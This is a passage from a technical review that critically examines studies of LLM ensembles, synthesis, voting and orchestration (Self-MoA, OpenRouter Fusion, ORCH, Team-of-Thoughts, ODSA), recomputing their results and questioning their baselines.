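|---|---|---|---|
| Best member, one answer | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% |
| Best of the 13 mixes | 68.9% | 47.0% | 67.6% |
| Self-MoA, Qwen2-7B combines | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% |
| Self-MoA, best member combines | 69.0% | 52.6% | 69.8% |

The second row has an advantage because it reports the best mix for each test, chosen after the scores were known. Even so, every mix scored below a single answer from the best member on CRUX and MATH. The MATH column also shows that a weak synthesiser can lower the score. Qwen2-7B alone scores only 53.8% on MATH, and when it combined the specialist's answers, the result was worse than one answer from the specialist.

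On MATH, Self-MoA scored only 0.2 points higher than a single call while using several times the computation. Li and colleagues did not include an ordinary majority vote on these tests, although it would have needed less computation and suits MATH well. Their results are therefore strong evidence against mixing unequal models, but weaker evidence for synthesis on problems with exact answers.

### Quality against diversity

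To find out why the mixes lost, Li and colleagues measured the quality and diversity of about 70 sets of six candidates on each test, varying the models and the sampling temperature. Quality, q, is the average accuracy of the six candidates. Diversity, d, is the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct answers a set contains. The score is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues of K/n, where K is the matrix of pairwise similarities between answers and n is the number of answers. It ranges from 1 for six identical answers to 6 for six answers with nothing in common.

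They then fitted the equation

t = αq + βd + γ,

where t is the accuracy after synthesis. They first rescaled q and d so that one unit of each is one standard deviation among the sets they tested.

| | Quality (α) | Diversity (β) | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.6 | 1.8 | 77% |
| CRUX | 4.5 | 1.4 | 69% |
| MATH | 4.7 | 2.8 | 76% |

On CRUX, sets scored 4.5 points higher for each standard deviation of quality and 1.4 points higher for each standard deviation of diversity. Both effects were positive on every test, so diversity helped among sets of equal quality. The mixes lost because adding different models usually meant adding worse ones.

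The coefficients also depend on which models were in the pool, so the regression doesn't show that quality always matters two or three times as much as diversity. The three specialists ranged from 28% to 50% on CRUX, so one standard deviation of quality was a large difference there. In a pool of models with nearly equal scores, quality would vary much less, and diversity could matter more.

### Where mixing still won

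Li and colleagues looked for such cases. In one, they pooled the three tests and assumed that the system didn't know which test a question came from. The best single model for Self-MoA was then the code model, which averaged 59.7%. Two mixes of the code and mathematics models beat it by 0.17 and 0.35 points. With the right specialist for each test, Self-MoA reached 62.7%, or 63.8% when the specialist also combined the answers. A router that recognised the subject of each question would therefore have gained far more than either mix.

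Another case used Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which both score about 66% on MMLU. A mix of three answers from each reached 70.7%, compared with 69.0% for six answers from Qwen and 71.3% for six from Llama. Two models with the same accuracy can evidently differ in how useful their answers are to a synthesiser.

The clearest gain came from adding Llama's answers after a sequential version of Self-MoA had combined 30 answers from Qwen, a few at a time. This raised accuracy by around 2%. Adding answers from the code model, which scores 5 points lower than Qwen on MMLU, lowered accuracy by more than 1.5%. Part of Llama's benefit may again be that its answers are better than Qwen's, since Llama alone had done better than Qwen alone.

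### Picking the best answer instead of blending

*When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) responds that the earlier studies reached opposite conclusions because both relied on synthesis. It attributes a mixed team's advantage to the occasional outstanding answer, which a good judge can pick but a synthesiser dilutes with weaker ones.

They express this with a simple formula. Let M be the average quality of a mixed team's candidates, O the average quality of the best candidate for each question, and μ the average quality of the best model. A judge of skill s gets a result of M + s(O − M), so s = 0 is a random pick and s = 1 a perfect one. The mixed team beats the best model when s is greater than

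s* = (μ − M) / (O − M).

If the best model averages 80 points, the team's candidates average 70 and the best candidate averages 90, then s* is 0.5. The judge has to gain more than half of the possible 20-point improvement for the team to outscore the best model.

The experiment compared each team's answers with a single answer from Claude Opus on 42 tasks in seven categories. Teams of different models won 81.0% of these comparisons when a judge picked one answer, 49.6% with a majority vote and 17.9% with synthesis. A team of Opus copies with a judge won 51.2%.

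These figures overstate the effect. When the judges had not helped pick the answers, the win rates shrank by 53% to 67%, although the order of the methods stayed much the same. The formula also assumes that answers from copies of one model don't differ enough for a judge to choose between them. Independent judges did call every comparison involving the Opus copies a tie, but the assumption is wrong for code and mathematics, where repeated attempts by one model can raise coverage considerably.

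The poor result for synthesis conflicts with both earlier papers, where synthesis beat picking one answer. All three comparisons depend on model graders and particular prompts, so none settles which method is better for open-ended text. Maryanskyy and colleagues show that a mixed team can lose with one method and win with another, so a test of diversity should try more than one method.

### What the extra candidates contribute

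Kim (2026), in *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, used GPT-5.6 Luna as the synthesiser throughout and changed only the candidate answers it received. The test was 200 short-answer questions from FRAMES, which require facts from several sources. One team consisted of Solar Mini4, Qwen3.8-Flash and Haiku 4.5, and the other of Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and Sonnet 5.5 with more room to reason.

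| Candidates given to Luna | Weaker team | Stronger team |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| One | 45.2% | 55.3% |
| One, copied three times | 38.8% | 58.7% |
| Three, from different models | 41.5% | 62.0% |

Luna scored lower with candidates from the three weaker models than it did without help. Candidates from the stronger team raised its score by 15.5 points. Seeing one candidate accounted for 8.8 of those points, averaged over the team's three models. Luna scored 6.7 points higher with all three candidates than with one, but only 3.3 points higher than with three copies of the same candidate. Repeating a text therefore affects a synthesiser even though it adds no information. Repetition lowered the score when candidates were weak and raised it when they were strong.

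Neither control tests the best member alone. In an earlier run with a somewhat different set-up, Gemini alone scored 61.5%, almost the same as the full team's 62.0%. Most of the apparent gain may therefore come from Luna receiving a stronger model's answers. The experiment also has no condition with three separate answers from Gemini, the equivalent of Self-MoA.

Candidate answers can also leave out useful information. In another experiment, Kim divided the source texts for each FRAMES question among three copies of one model and gave their answers to Luna. Luna scored 47.2% with the answers alone, 65.6% with the sources alone and 65.7% with both. On a second test, MultiHopRAG, adding the answers to the sources lowered its score from 91.0% to 80.7%. A synthesiser should therefore have the sources, though poor candidates can still mislead it.

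### OpenRouter's Fusion, taken apart

OpenRouter, which sells access to models from many companies, launched a synthesis product called Fusion in June 2026. *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion* (Thomas) describes how it works and reports the company's own test. A panel of models answers the request in parallel, with web search. A judge model then reads the answers and lists where they agree, where they contradict each other, what only one of them found and what they all missed. Finally, a model uses this analysis to write the answer. Fusion is a form of synthesis with an extra step, since the judge analyses the answers rather than picking a winner.

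The test used DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks in ten areas, including law, medicine and finance. Each task has about 39 weighted criteria, roughly half of them for factual accuracy. Some criteria subtract points for errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded every response three times. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the final answer for all the panels below.

| System | Score | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
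| Opus 4.8 alone | 58.8% | |
| Opus 4.8 with a second Opus 4.8 | 65.5% | +6.7 |
| Opus 4.8 with GPT-5.5 | 67.6% | +2.1 |
| Opus 4.8 with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3% | +0.7 |

The panel of Opus and GPT-5.5 gained 8.8 points over Opus alone. Opus fused with itself gained 6.7 points, about three quarters as much, so at most 2.1 points in this comparison can be credited to using a different model. GPT-5.5 alone is slightly stronger than Opus on this test, at 60.0%, and the company did not report a result for GPT-5.5 fused with itself, so some of the 2.1 points may come from adding a better model rather than from combining different ones.

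The 6.7-point gain may also come from extra research as well as synthesis. Every run had a fixed budget of tool calls, so two copies of Opus could search about twice as much as one. Thomas suggests that Opus would score higher with a larger tool budget. The test did not include a single Opus run with twice the budget, which would show how much of the gain comes from more research and how much from synthesis.

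Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 45.4% alone, yet adding it to the panel didn't lower the score. In the Self-MoA results, by contrast, adding weaker models reduced performance. Weak members may do less harm in research reports, because they can still find sources that the others missed, and the synthesiser can ignore the rest of their work. However, Gemini was also the grader, which could favour a panel that included it. The change of 0.7 points could also easily be chance, and the company gives no margins of error.

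Two other panels lack a same-model control. On the 93 tasks that Claude Fable 5's content filters allowed, Fable 5 with GPT-5.5 scored 69.0%, and Fable 5 alone scored 65.3%. A panel of three cheaper models, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 64.7% at half of Fable's cost. The panel beat DeepSeek, its best member, by 4.4 points, but Opus wrote the final answer, and two copies of Opus scored slightly higher than the panel.

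The choice of grader can move DRACO scores by 10 to 25 points, although the ranking of systems is more stable. During early runs, the models found the grading criteria online, and OpenRouter blocked those pages before producing the published results. The larger limit is the type of task. A report earns points for every correct fact it includes, so there is nearly always something to gain from combining two reports. A mathematics problem has only one answer, and two programs are hard to merge. OpenRouter did not test mathematics or coding, and it says that Fusion doesn't replace a coding model.

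A Fusion call often takes two to three times as long as an ordinary one. vLLM's *Beyond One Model* describes a similar feature that a router turns on only for requests likely to benefit, such as difficult research questions. It cites OpenRouter's scores as a reason to try the method and says larger public tests are still needed.

### Why the most popular program can be wrong

*Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen, 2025) studied ten open models from five families, each with about 7 to 16 billion weights. Every model wrote ten programs per problem, for a pool of 100. The researchers assumed that a developer would check at most ten programs, so each selection method had to choose ten, and a problem counted as solved if any of the ten passed the tests.

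One method used CodeBLEU, which compares the text, structure and data flow of two programs, to choose the ten programs most similar to the rest of the pool. Another used CodeBLEU to choose ten programs that differed as much as possible from each other. The simplest method took one program from each model. The table shows the number of problems solved on two sets of Java bugs, Defects4J and HumanEval-Java, and on LiveCodeBench.

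| | Defects4J (525) | HumanEval-Java (164) | LiveCodeBench (454) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, its ten programs | 112 | 122 | 155 |
| Ten most similar programs | 25 | 69 | 103 |
| One program from each model | 97 | 123 | 169 |
| Ten most varied programs | 164 | 127 | 160 |
| All 100 programs | 205 | 141 | 185 |

Choosing the most typical programs solved fewer problems than the best single model on all three tests. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues call this the popularity trap. Models often make the same plausible mistake in nearly the same words, while correct solutions can look quite different. A bug fix may also differ from the faulty version by a single character, which barely changes a similarity score.

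The scoring method makes the trap look worse than it would be for a single final answer. One success is enough, so ten varied programs count as ten separate guesses, while ten nearly identical programs amount to little more than one. The results show how to choose programs for testing, but not whether a varied choice would help a system that must return one program without running any tests.

The comparison with the best model also used unequal budgets. Both sides tested ten programs, but the team chose its ten from 100. If the best model had also written 100 and the same method had picked the ten most varied, the team's lead on Defects4J might have been smaller. The simple method was less reliable in small teams. For 17 of the 45 pairs of models, taking five programs from each solved fewer Defects4J bugs than the better model did alone.

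Voting on code works better when it compares what programs do rather than how they are written. The voting system runs every candidate on the same inputs, groups those that give the same outputs, and returns a program from the largest group. *Semantic Voting* (2026) tested such methods on MBPP+ in 18 set-ups. A correct program lost the vote on only 1.5% to 2.7% of problems, and most failures occurred because no candidate was correct.

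When voting failed, the popularity trap was still the reason, since the largest group of programs shared the same mistake. In 88 of 119 such cases, the model's answer at temperature zero was right. For one model, that single answer scored 95.2%, while choosing among samples drawn at a higher temperature scored 91.0% to 92.3%. The higher temperature made the candidates more varied but also worse, the same trade-off that Li and colleagues found when they mixed models.

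Models can also combine answers at every step of a longer coding job. *Model Fusion*, a test by LiteLLM, a company that makes software for calling many models, used 21 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. Claude Fable 5 solved nine alone. When Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 each proposed the next step and Fable combined the proposals, the team solved 14. It solved six tasks that Fable alone had not, but ran out of time on one that Fable had solved. If fusion made no difference, a split at least as uneven as six to one would still occur about one time in eight. The company ran each system once and calls the result directional. It also didn't test Fable combining several of its own proposals, so the extra tasks can't be credited to the other models. Fusion raised the total cost by 36% and the median time per step from 6 to 30 seconds.

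### The baselines behind ORCH's gains

Some reported gains from combining models are far larger than any of these. *ORCH* (Zhou and Chan, 2026) reports that a team of GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-chat and Grok-2 solved 94.0% of 300 GSM8K problems, while its best member alone solved 44.0%. In this system, one model divides a question into three sub-questions, each of the three models writes about 500 words analyzing one sub-question, and a final model reads the analyses and decides on an answer.

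| | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.3% | 45.0% | 27.7% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 73.0% | 55.7% | 44.0% |
| Grok-2 | 76.7% | 51.0% | 41.3% |
| Majority vote | 74.0% | 50.7% | 39.7% |
| ORCH | 81.3% | 73.3% | 94.0% |

The single-model scores on GSM8K are implausibly low for models that reason before they answer. Even PaLM 540B, from 2022, did better than all three once its prompt included worked steps. The three single models also took only 0.6 to 1.4 seconds per problem, too little for much written reasoning, while ORCH took 11.5 seconds. Zhou and Chan also state that the models in the majority vote return only an answer.

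The baselines therefore probably answered directly while the team wrote out its reasoning, so the comparison mostly measures the benefit of chain of thought. The gains over the best member fit this explanation. They were 50 points on multi-step arithmetic word problems, 17.6 on MMLU-Pro, and 4.6 on MMLU, which depends more on knowledge. The MMLU gain was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.09).

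Removing Grok-2 from ORCH lowered its MMLU-Pro score only from 73.3% to 70.0%, so most of the gain didn't depend on having three models. The paper doesn't compare ORCH with a single model that answers the same three sub-questions at the same length and then decides, so the results can't show whether ORCH gains anything from using different models.

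## An orchestrator that calls other models as tools: Team-of-Thoughts

In Team-of-Thoughts, an orchestrator model chooses which other models to ask about each question (routing) and then combines their answers (synthesis). It calls these language models as tools, using the same feature that lets a model request a web search or run a program. Wong and colleagues, at Imperial College London and Microsoft Research, published the paper in February 2026 and revised it in March.

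### Choosing the orchestrator and describing the workers

The system needs no training, but it does need a small calibration set, which is a set of questions with known answers. Its first use is to choose the orchestrator. Wong and colleagues argue that solving problems and combining other models' answers are different skills, so they test each candidate in the job itself. Candidate m gets a score for each category of task c, such as mathematics or coding:

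Score(m, c) = (1/n) Σ 1[ŷₘ(q) = y(q)].

The sum runs over the n calibration questions in the category. For each question q, y(q) is the correct answer and ŷₘ(q) is the answer the candidate gives after reading the workers' answers. The bracket is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise, so the score is the share of questions the candidate answers correctly. The candidate with the highest score becomes the orchestrator for that category.

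Wong and colleagues give every candidate the same budget in money and convert it into a token limit for each model. With one cent, a model that costs $1 per million tokens could write 10,000 tokens, while one that costs $10 could write only 1,000. The score therefore depends on price as well as skill. DeepSeek V3.2 Exp became the orchestrator for mathematics and GPT-5-mini for coding, although three of the other models score higher than GPT-5-mini on LiveCodeBench when working alone.

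Qin and colleagues found similar evidence that a weak solver can orchestrate well. The open model Qwen3.6-35B answers 19% of their Humanity's Last Exam questions correctly on its own. As the orchestrator of Claude Sonnet 4.6 solvers in ATLAS, it reached 56%, the same as Sonnet in that role. On LiveCodeBench, it reached 78.3% as orchestrator, compared with 82.3% for Sonnet, so the quality of the orchestrator still matters on some tasks.

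Each worker also uses the calibration set to write a profile of itself. It answers the questions, and the software grades its answers. The worker then receives the questions, its answers and the correct solutions, with instructions to classify each problem, mark it as passed or failed, and explain what went wrong. Finally, it summarises its strengths, typical mistakes and overall reliability. A profile might describe a model as reliable in algebra but prone to errors with negative numbers.

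The orchestrator has these profiles in its prompt when a new question arrives. It picks two workers, which reason separately and return their answers. The orchestrator judges the answers, adds its own reasoning, and either calls more workers or writes the final answer. It can therefore reject both answers and give a third.

### The Gaussian-mixture picture

To explain why using different models should help, Wong and colleagues treat a model's possible answers to a question as a cloud of points that follows a multivariate Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in several dimensions. Each step of a chain of thought moves the cloud, ideally towards the right answer. If the right answer is far from where the cloud starts, the chain may need too many steps or get stuck.

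Several different models start with clouds in different places, so one of them may already be close. The orchestrator's answers then follow a weighted mixture of the workers' distributions:

p(answer | D) ≈ Σ wᵢ pᵢ(answer | D, Zᵢ).

Here Zᵢ is the reasoning of worker i, and wᵢ is the weight the orchestrator gives that worker. The weights add up to 1.

Team-of-Thoughts presents this as a conceptual framework rather than a literal description, because the orchestrator sees only one answer from each worker, not the worker's whole distribution of possible answers, and most of the weights are zero because it calls only a few of the available models. The geometry is also loose, since 399 is no more correct than 466 when the right answer is 400.

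The formula also doesn't explain how a team could beat its best member. On any one question, a mixture's chance of being right is the weighted average of its members' chances. If one worker is right 90% of the time and another 70%, equal weights give 80%, and no choice of weights gives more than 90%. An orchestrator can do better only by comparing the workers' answers. If their errors are independent and the orchestrator always recognises a right answer, it will be right 97% of the time. The benefit therefore depends as much on the orchestrator's judgement as on the variety of its workers.

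### Seven models and five tests

The experiments used seven models from 2025 or earlier. The table gives the pass@1 of each model, of the team, and of two other multi-agent methods. The last row gives the oracle's score, which equals the seven models' coverage.

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.0% | 74.7% | 95.6% | 81.8% | 48.2% |
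| GPT-5-mini | 88.7% | 73.3% | 92.7% | 82.4% | 64.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.7% | 71.3% | 96.5% | 84.4% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | 94.7% | 94.0% | 91.3% | 80.2% | 76.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.3% | 73.3% | 89.2% | 79.2% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 93.3% | 89.4% | 93.2% | 83.2% | 67.5% |
| Phi-4 | 13.3% | 10.7% | 74.8% | 63.1% | 24.8% |
| Majority vote | 93.3% | 93.3% | – | – | – |
| AgentVerse | 80.0% | 60.0% | 91.5% | 79.4% | 65.9% |
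| Team-of-Thoughts | 96.0% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 85.9% | 77.9% |
| Oracle | 96.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90.5% |

The team has the highest pass@1 on four of the five tests. On HumanEval+, it scores slightly below Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Wong and colleagues note, and further below Gemini 3 Flash.

### Where the 16 points come from

The abstract compares Team-of-Thoughts' 96.0% on AIME 2024 with 80.0% for a team of copies with assigned roles. The team of copies was AgentVerse, the recruit-and-discuss system described earlier, running on GPT-5-mini. The two teams differ in several ways at once, because GPT-5-mini is neither Team-of-Thoughts' mathematics orchestrator nor its best member. The single-model scores allow the gap to be split into three parts.

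| Percentage points | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From AgentVerse to GPT-5-mini alone | +8.7 | +13.3 | +1.2 | +3.0 | −1.1 |
| From GPT-5-mini to the best single model | +6.0 | +20.7 | +3.8 | +2.1 | +11.6 |
| From the best single model to the team | +1.3 | +1.3 | −1.1 | +1.5 | +1.4 |
| Whole gap | +16.0 | +35.3 | +3.9 | +6.6 | +12.0 |

More than half of the gap between Team-of-Thoughts and AgentVerse on AIME 2024 exists because AgentVerse scored lower than a single call to its own model, GPT-5-mini. Another 6 points come from replacing GPT-5-mini with DeepSeek. Everything the team does beyond calling DeepSeek once accounts for only the remaining 1.3 points.

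AgentVerse also scored lower than GPT-5-mini alone on three of the other four tests. On the fourth, LiveCodeBench, it solved about two more problems than GPT-5-mini, and nearly all of Team-of-Thoughts' lead over it there comes from using a stronger model. AgentVerse is therefore a weak baseline in these experiments, and a large lead over it is weak evidence for the value of mixing models.

### The gains counted in problems

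The next table converts the scores into the average number of problems solved per attempt. The figures for MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench assume 378 and 182 problems respectively, the sizes that fit the reported percentages.

| | Best single model | Team | Difference | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30) | 28.4, DeepSeek | 28.8 | +0.4 | 29 |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 28.2, DeepSeek | 28.6 | +0.4 | 30 |
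| HumanEval+ (164) | 158.2, Gemini | 156.3 | −1.9 | 164 |
| MBPP+ (378) | 319.2, Gemini | 324.8 | +5.6 | 378 |
| LiveCodeBench (182) | 139.2, DeepSeek | 141.8 | +2.6 | 165 |

On each AIME exam, the team's lead is less than half a problem. If both systems made five attempts at every problem, as the percentages suggest, the team was right 144 times out of 150 on AIME 2024 and DeepSeek 142 times. A different random seed could easily reverse that difference. The team's gain of 2.6 problems on LiveCodeBench is also small for a set of 182, and it disappears when each system gets more attempts. With three attempts, DeepSeek solves 86.7% of the problems at least once and the team 85.1%. With five, DeepSeek solves 161 problems and the team 160.

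A team attempt also uses more computation than a DeepSeek attempt, because the orchestrator chooses the workers, two workers each write a solution, and the orchestrator then writes the final answer. If the token limits (20,000 for mathematics and 4,096 for code) applied to each call, the team could write several times as much as DeepSeek about the same problem. One model allowed to reason for longer might do as well. Qin and colleagues list a LiveCodeBench leaderboard score of 80.2% for o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, at its high reasoning setting. That is higher than the team's 77.9%, although the leaderboard may cover a different set of contest problems.

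### A vote among DeepSeek's own attempts

Wong and colleagues do not report a majority vote over repeated answers from DeepSeek, which would be a natural baseline for AIME. Readers can work out the vote's result from the pass@k scores, again assuming five attempts per problem.

DeepSeek's scores on AIME 2025 imply that it got one problem wrong in four of five attempts and no other problem wrong more than twice. Its pass@1 of 94.0% means that 9 of its 150 attempts were wrong, and its pass@5 of 100% means that it solved every problem at least once. Its pass@3 of 98.67% means that 1.33% of the possible groups of three attempts at the same problem were entirely wrong. Five attempts contain ten such groups, so four of the 300 groups across the 30 problems were entirely wrong. Three wrong attempts at a problem produce one entirely wrong group, and four produce four. Four problems with three wrong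 attempts each would require 12 wrong attempts, but there were only nine, so all four groups must come from one problem with four wrong attempts.

DeepSeek was therefore right in at least three of its five attempts on 29 of the 30 problems, so a majority vote over its five answers would have scored at least 96.7%. By the same calculation, it got one AIME 2024 problem wrong all five times and no other problem wrong more than twice, so a majority vote would also have scored 96.7% on that test.

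The team scored 95.3% and 96.0%. These differences are too small to show that voting is better, but the team has no visible advantage over asking DeepSeek five times. The majority vote in the results table, which scored 93.3% on both exams, can't be a vote over these attempts. It scored lower than DeepSeek alone, which can happen when one model is much stronger than most of the others.

### MBPP+ and the distance to the oracle

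The best evidence for the team comes from MBPP+, where it leads the best single model by 1.5 points with one attempt, 2.6 with three and 2.1 with five. Over five attempts, the team solved 339 problems at least once, while GPT-5-mini, the best single model by that measure, solved 331.

Even a perfect method of choosing among five Gemini answers would not have matched the team on MBPP+. Gemini solved 84.4% of the problems with one attempt, and at least one of five attempts was correct on only 85.5%, because it tends to fail on the same problems each time. The team's single answer was right slightly more often, on 85.9% of the problems.

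GPT-5-mini varies more from one attempt to the next, and its coverage rose from 82.4% with one attempt to 87.6% with five. A GPT-5-mini orchestrator that called copies of itself might therefore also have reached 85.9%, if it could identify enough of the correct programs. Over five attempts, the team reached 89.7%, more than any single model did in five, but five team attempts include at least ten worker calls plus the orchestrator's own work.

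The oracle scores suggest that the seven models differ in which problems they solve. For every MBPP+ problem, at least one model found a solution, but no model solved more than 84.4% of the problems with a single attempt. The team achieved only about a tenth of the gain that perfect selection could add. On MBPP+, the team scored 1.5 points above Gemini and the oracle scored 15.6 points above it, which left the team 53 problems short of the oracle. On LiveCodeBench, the team scored 1.4 points above DeepSeek and the oracle scored 14 points above it, which left the team 23 problems short.

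Part of that gap may be luck. The team also calls only two workers at a time, so a right answer from a third model may never reach the orchestrator. Even so, the team could have gained far more from an orchestrator that chose and judged better than from more models.

The results look better when the team is compared with its orchestrator alone. GPT-5-mini scores 64.8% on LiveCodeBench by itself and 77.9% when it directs the team. This 13-point gain shows that a modest orchestrator can find strong workers and use their answers without making those answers worse. But the calibration questions could have identified DeepSeek as the strongest model for this test, and a fixed rule of sending it every question would have produced almost all of the gain.

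### What the orchestrator should read

In one experiment, Wong and colleagues tested whether the profiles contain useful information by replacing them with a random choice of workers. Random choice is a weak baseline in this pool, however. Two in seven random pairs of the seven models include Phi-4, which solves only 13.3% of AIME 2024 problems, so profiles could beat random choice just by keeping the orchestrator away from Phi-4. A stricter test would compare the profiles with always calling the two models that have the best calibration scores, to check whether reading the profiles for each question adds anything.

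Another experiment gave the orchestrator the workers' full reasoning. This lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 95.3% to 78.7%, or about five more wrong answers on a 30-problem exam. DeepSeek scores 94.0% on its own, so the orchestrator did much worse with the extra text than it would have without calling any other model.

Shortened reasoning can be useful, as the solvers' summaries were in ATLAS. In *ODSA*, Meng and Zhang (2026) also condense each worker's reasoning into numbered steps, with a limit of about 700 words. They argue that an orchestrator whose context is full of complete derivations would start re-solving the problem instead of managing the work.

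### More workers and larger pools

Wong and colleagues also tried pools of up to 100 models and found that calling eight models at a time did worse than calling two. To check whether the answers were too long to fit in the orchestrator's context, they raised its limit from 16,000 tokens to 128,000 while calling eight models at a time from a pool of 25.

| Context limit | Pass@1 | Pass@3 | Pass@5 |
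|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 60.3% | 83.8% | 86.2% |
| 32,000 | 59.8% | 83.0% | 85.7% |
| 64,000 | 59.4% | 83.4% | 86.5% |
| 128,000 | 60.3% | 83.0% | 85.5% |

The longer context made no difference, so Wong and colleagues conclude that performance is limited by the orchestrator's ability to combine answers, not by the room for them in its context. The scores are consistent with the 378 problems of MBPP+, where the usual team of seven models, called two at a time, scores 85.9% pass@1 and even Phi-4 alone scores 63.1%.

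The steep rise from one attempt to three suggests that technical failures, such as programs cut off by the token limit or answers in the wrong format, are another possible cause. If a team could solve 86.5% of the problems but lost 30% of its attempts at random, it would score 60.6% with one attempt, 84.2% with three and 86.3% with five, very close to the first row of the table. Random losses are more typical of technical failures than of misjudgment, because an orchestrator that misjudged difficult problems would tend to fail on the same ones each time, and its score would rise more slowly. Reading the failed outputs would show which explanation is right. If the failures are technical, the experiment provides little evidence about how many answers an orchestrator can judge.

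### Small calibration sets

The choice of orchestrator and all the profiles depend on very few questions. Wong and colleagues calibrated on a random 10% of each coding test, which is about 16 questions for HumanEval+, 38 for MBPP+ and 18 for LiveCodeBench. For each AIME exam, they used 15 problems, half of the other year's exam. This keeps the exam's own problems out of the calibration set, but each calibration problem counts for 6.7 percentage points. As solvers, DeepSeek and Qwen differ by 4.6 points on AIME 2025, or about two thirds of one calibration problem. If their skill as orchestrators differs by a similar amount, the calibration score can't reliably show which one is better.

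The same weakness is more severe in profiles because they divide the questions further by type. A model that fails its only geometry question may describe itself as weak in geometry, and the orchestrator cannot detect that this description is based on a single answer.

The coding percentages are also consistent with scoring on the full test sets, so the team's score probably still included the calibration questions. Any advantage from this should be small because the profiles contain general descriptions rather than solutions, but the team's lead on these tests is also small.

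The choice of calibration questions affected the results on LiveCodeBench. Wong and colleagues suspected that a random sample represented the benchmark's varied problems poorly, so they grouped the problems by main idea, such as strings, grids or intervals, and took one question from each group. With this set, the orchestrator called the strongest single model about twice as often and pass@1 rose, but pass@5 fell slightly because the team's attempts became more alike.

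Better calibration thus improved the single answer by making the team behave more like its best member. If a larger calibration set continued this trend, the system would approach a router that sends nearly every question to DeepSeek.

### How the claims about cost changed

The February version of the paper reports that the team costs an order of magnitude less than AgentVerse and a fraction as much as majority voting. On the website of the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Wong and colleagues report a saving of two orders of magnitude and an AIME 2024 score of 96.67%. The abstract of the March version reports an AIME 2024 score of 96.00% and gives no figure for the saving. It adds LiveCodeBench scores of 77.91% for the team and 65.93% for the role-play baseline.

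The change in accuracy is trivial. A score of 96.67% is 29 problems out of 30, while 96.00% must be an average over several attempts, which is more reliable. The tenfold difference between the two cost claims matters more, but both describe savings relative to other multi-agent systems. AgentVerse is expensive because its experts discuss the problem over several messages, so a team can cost far less than AgentVerse and still cost more than a single call to DeepSeek.

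The March version opens with a chart of cost against accuracy that does include single models. The chart uses pass@5 on MBPP+, where the team has one of its clearest leads. A similar chart for pass@5 on LiveCodeBench would show DeepSeek slightly ahead in accuracy.

### The same arrangement with copies of one model

Wong and colleagues did not run a control in which the orchestrator calls only copies of a single model at equal budget. In that control, DeepSeek would call DeepSeek for mathematics, and GPT-5-mini would call two copies of Gemini for MBPP+. There is reason to expect that copies would do well, because in Self-MoA repeated answers from the best model beat a mixture of models.

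Differences between models can still matter a lot in other teams. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) ran the control in a different system. The mixed team averaged 66.7%, compared with 56.0% for copies of one member using the same strategies and 58.7% for one model with about the same compute.

ODSA comes closer to the design of Team-of-Thoughts, though without a mixed team for comparison. Meng and Zhang refer to Wong and colleagues' idea of starting each attempt from a deliberately chosen place, and try to do the same within a single model. Their orchestrator never solves the problem. It has three actions:

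- **Discover** sends a fresh copy to solve the problem by an approach that the orchestrator describes.
- **Compare** gives a copy several earlier solutions and asks for a better one.
- **Accept** proposes a final answer, which another copy tries to refute. If that copy finds a fault, it offers its own answer and the work continues.

Meng and Zhang tested ODSA on 50 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and 50 from LiveCodeBench, with three runs each. The table compares ODSA with a single attempt and with plain synthesis, which combines several attempts by the same model on about the same budget as ODSA. The last column shows ODSA's results on HLE when the orchestrator could ask for more attempts but not suggest an approach.

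| | One attempt | Plain synthesis | ODSA | ODSA without suggested approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, HLE | 42.7% | 60.7% | 60.7% | 60.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HLE | 45.3% | 52.7% | 50.0% | 57.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, HLE | 62.0% | 69.3% | 75.3% | 72.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B, LiveCodeBench | 81.3% | 90.0% | 95.3% | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B, LiveCodeBench | 86.7% | 90.0% | 90.0% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, LiveCodeBench | 98.7% | 98.7% | 99.3% | – |

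ODSA gained 9.0 points on average over a single attempt, at 9 to 22 times the cost. Plain synthesis gained 7.4 points, so most of the improvement came from generating and combining several answers. The orchestrator's decisions added the other 1.6 points, but this difference is uncertain because each test had only 50 questions.

These gains are much larger than the 1.3 to 1.5 points by which Team-of-Thoughts beat its best member on four tests. They show that an orchestrator can produce sizeable gains with no second model. But the comparison isn't enough to conclude that copies of one model make better workers than different models, because the two studies used different questions, models and budgets, and HLE leaves far more room for improvement than AIME.

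The last column shows that removing the suggested approaches left Gemma's score unchanged, lowered DeepSeek's by 3.3 points and raised GPT-OSS's by 7.3. Telling copies of one model to work differently therefore had no consistent benefit. This bears on the Gaussian picture, because if starting from different places were the main benefit, all three scores should have fallen. Different weights might provide variety that instructions can't, but this experiment doesn't test that.

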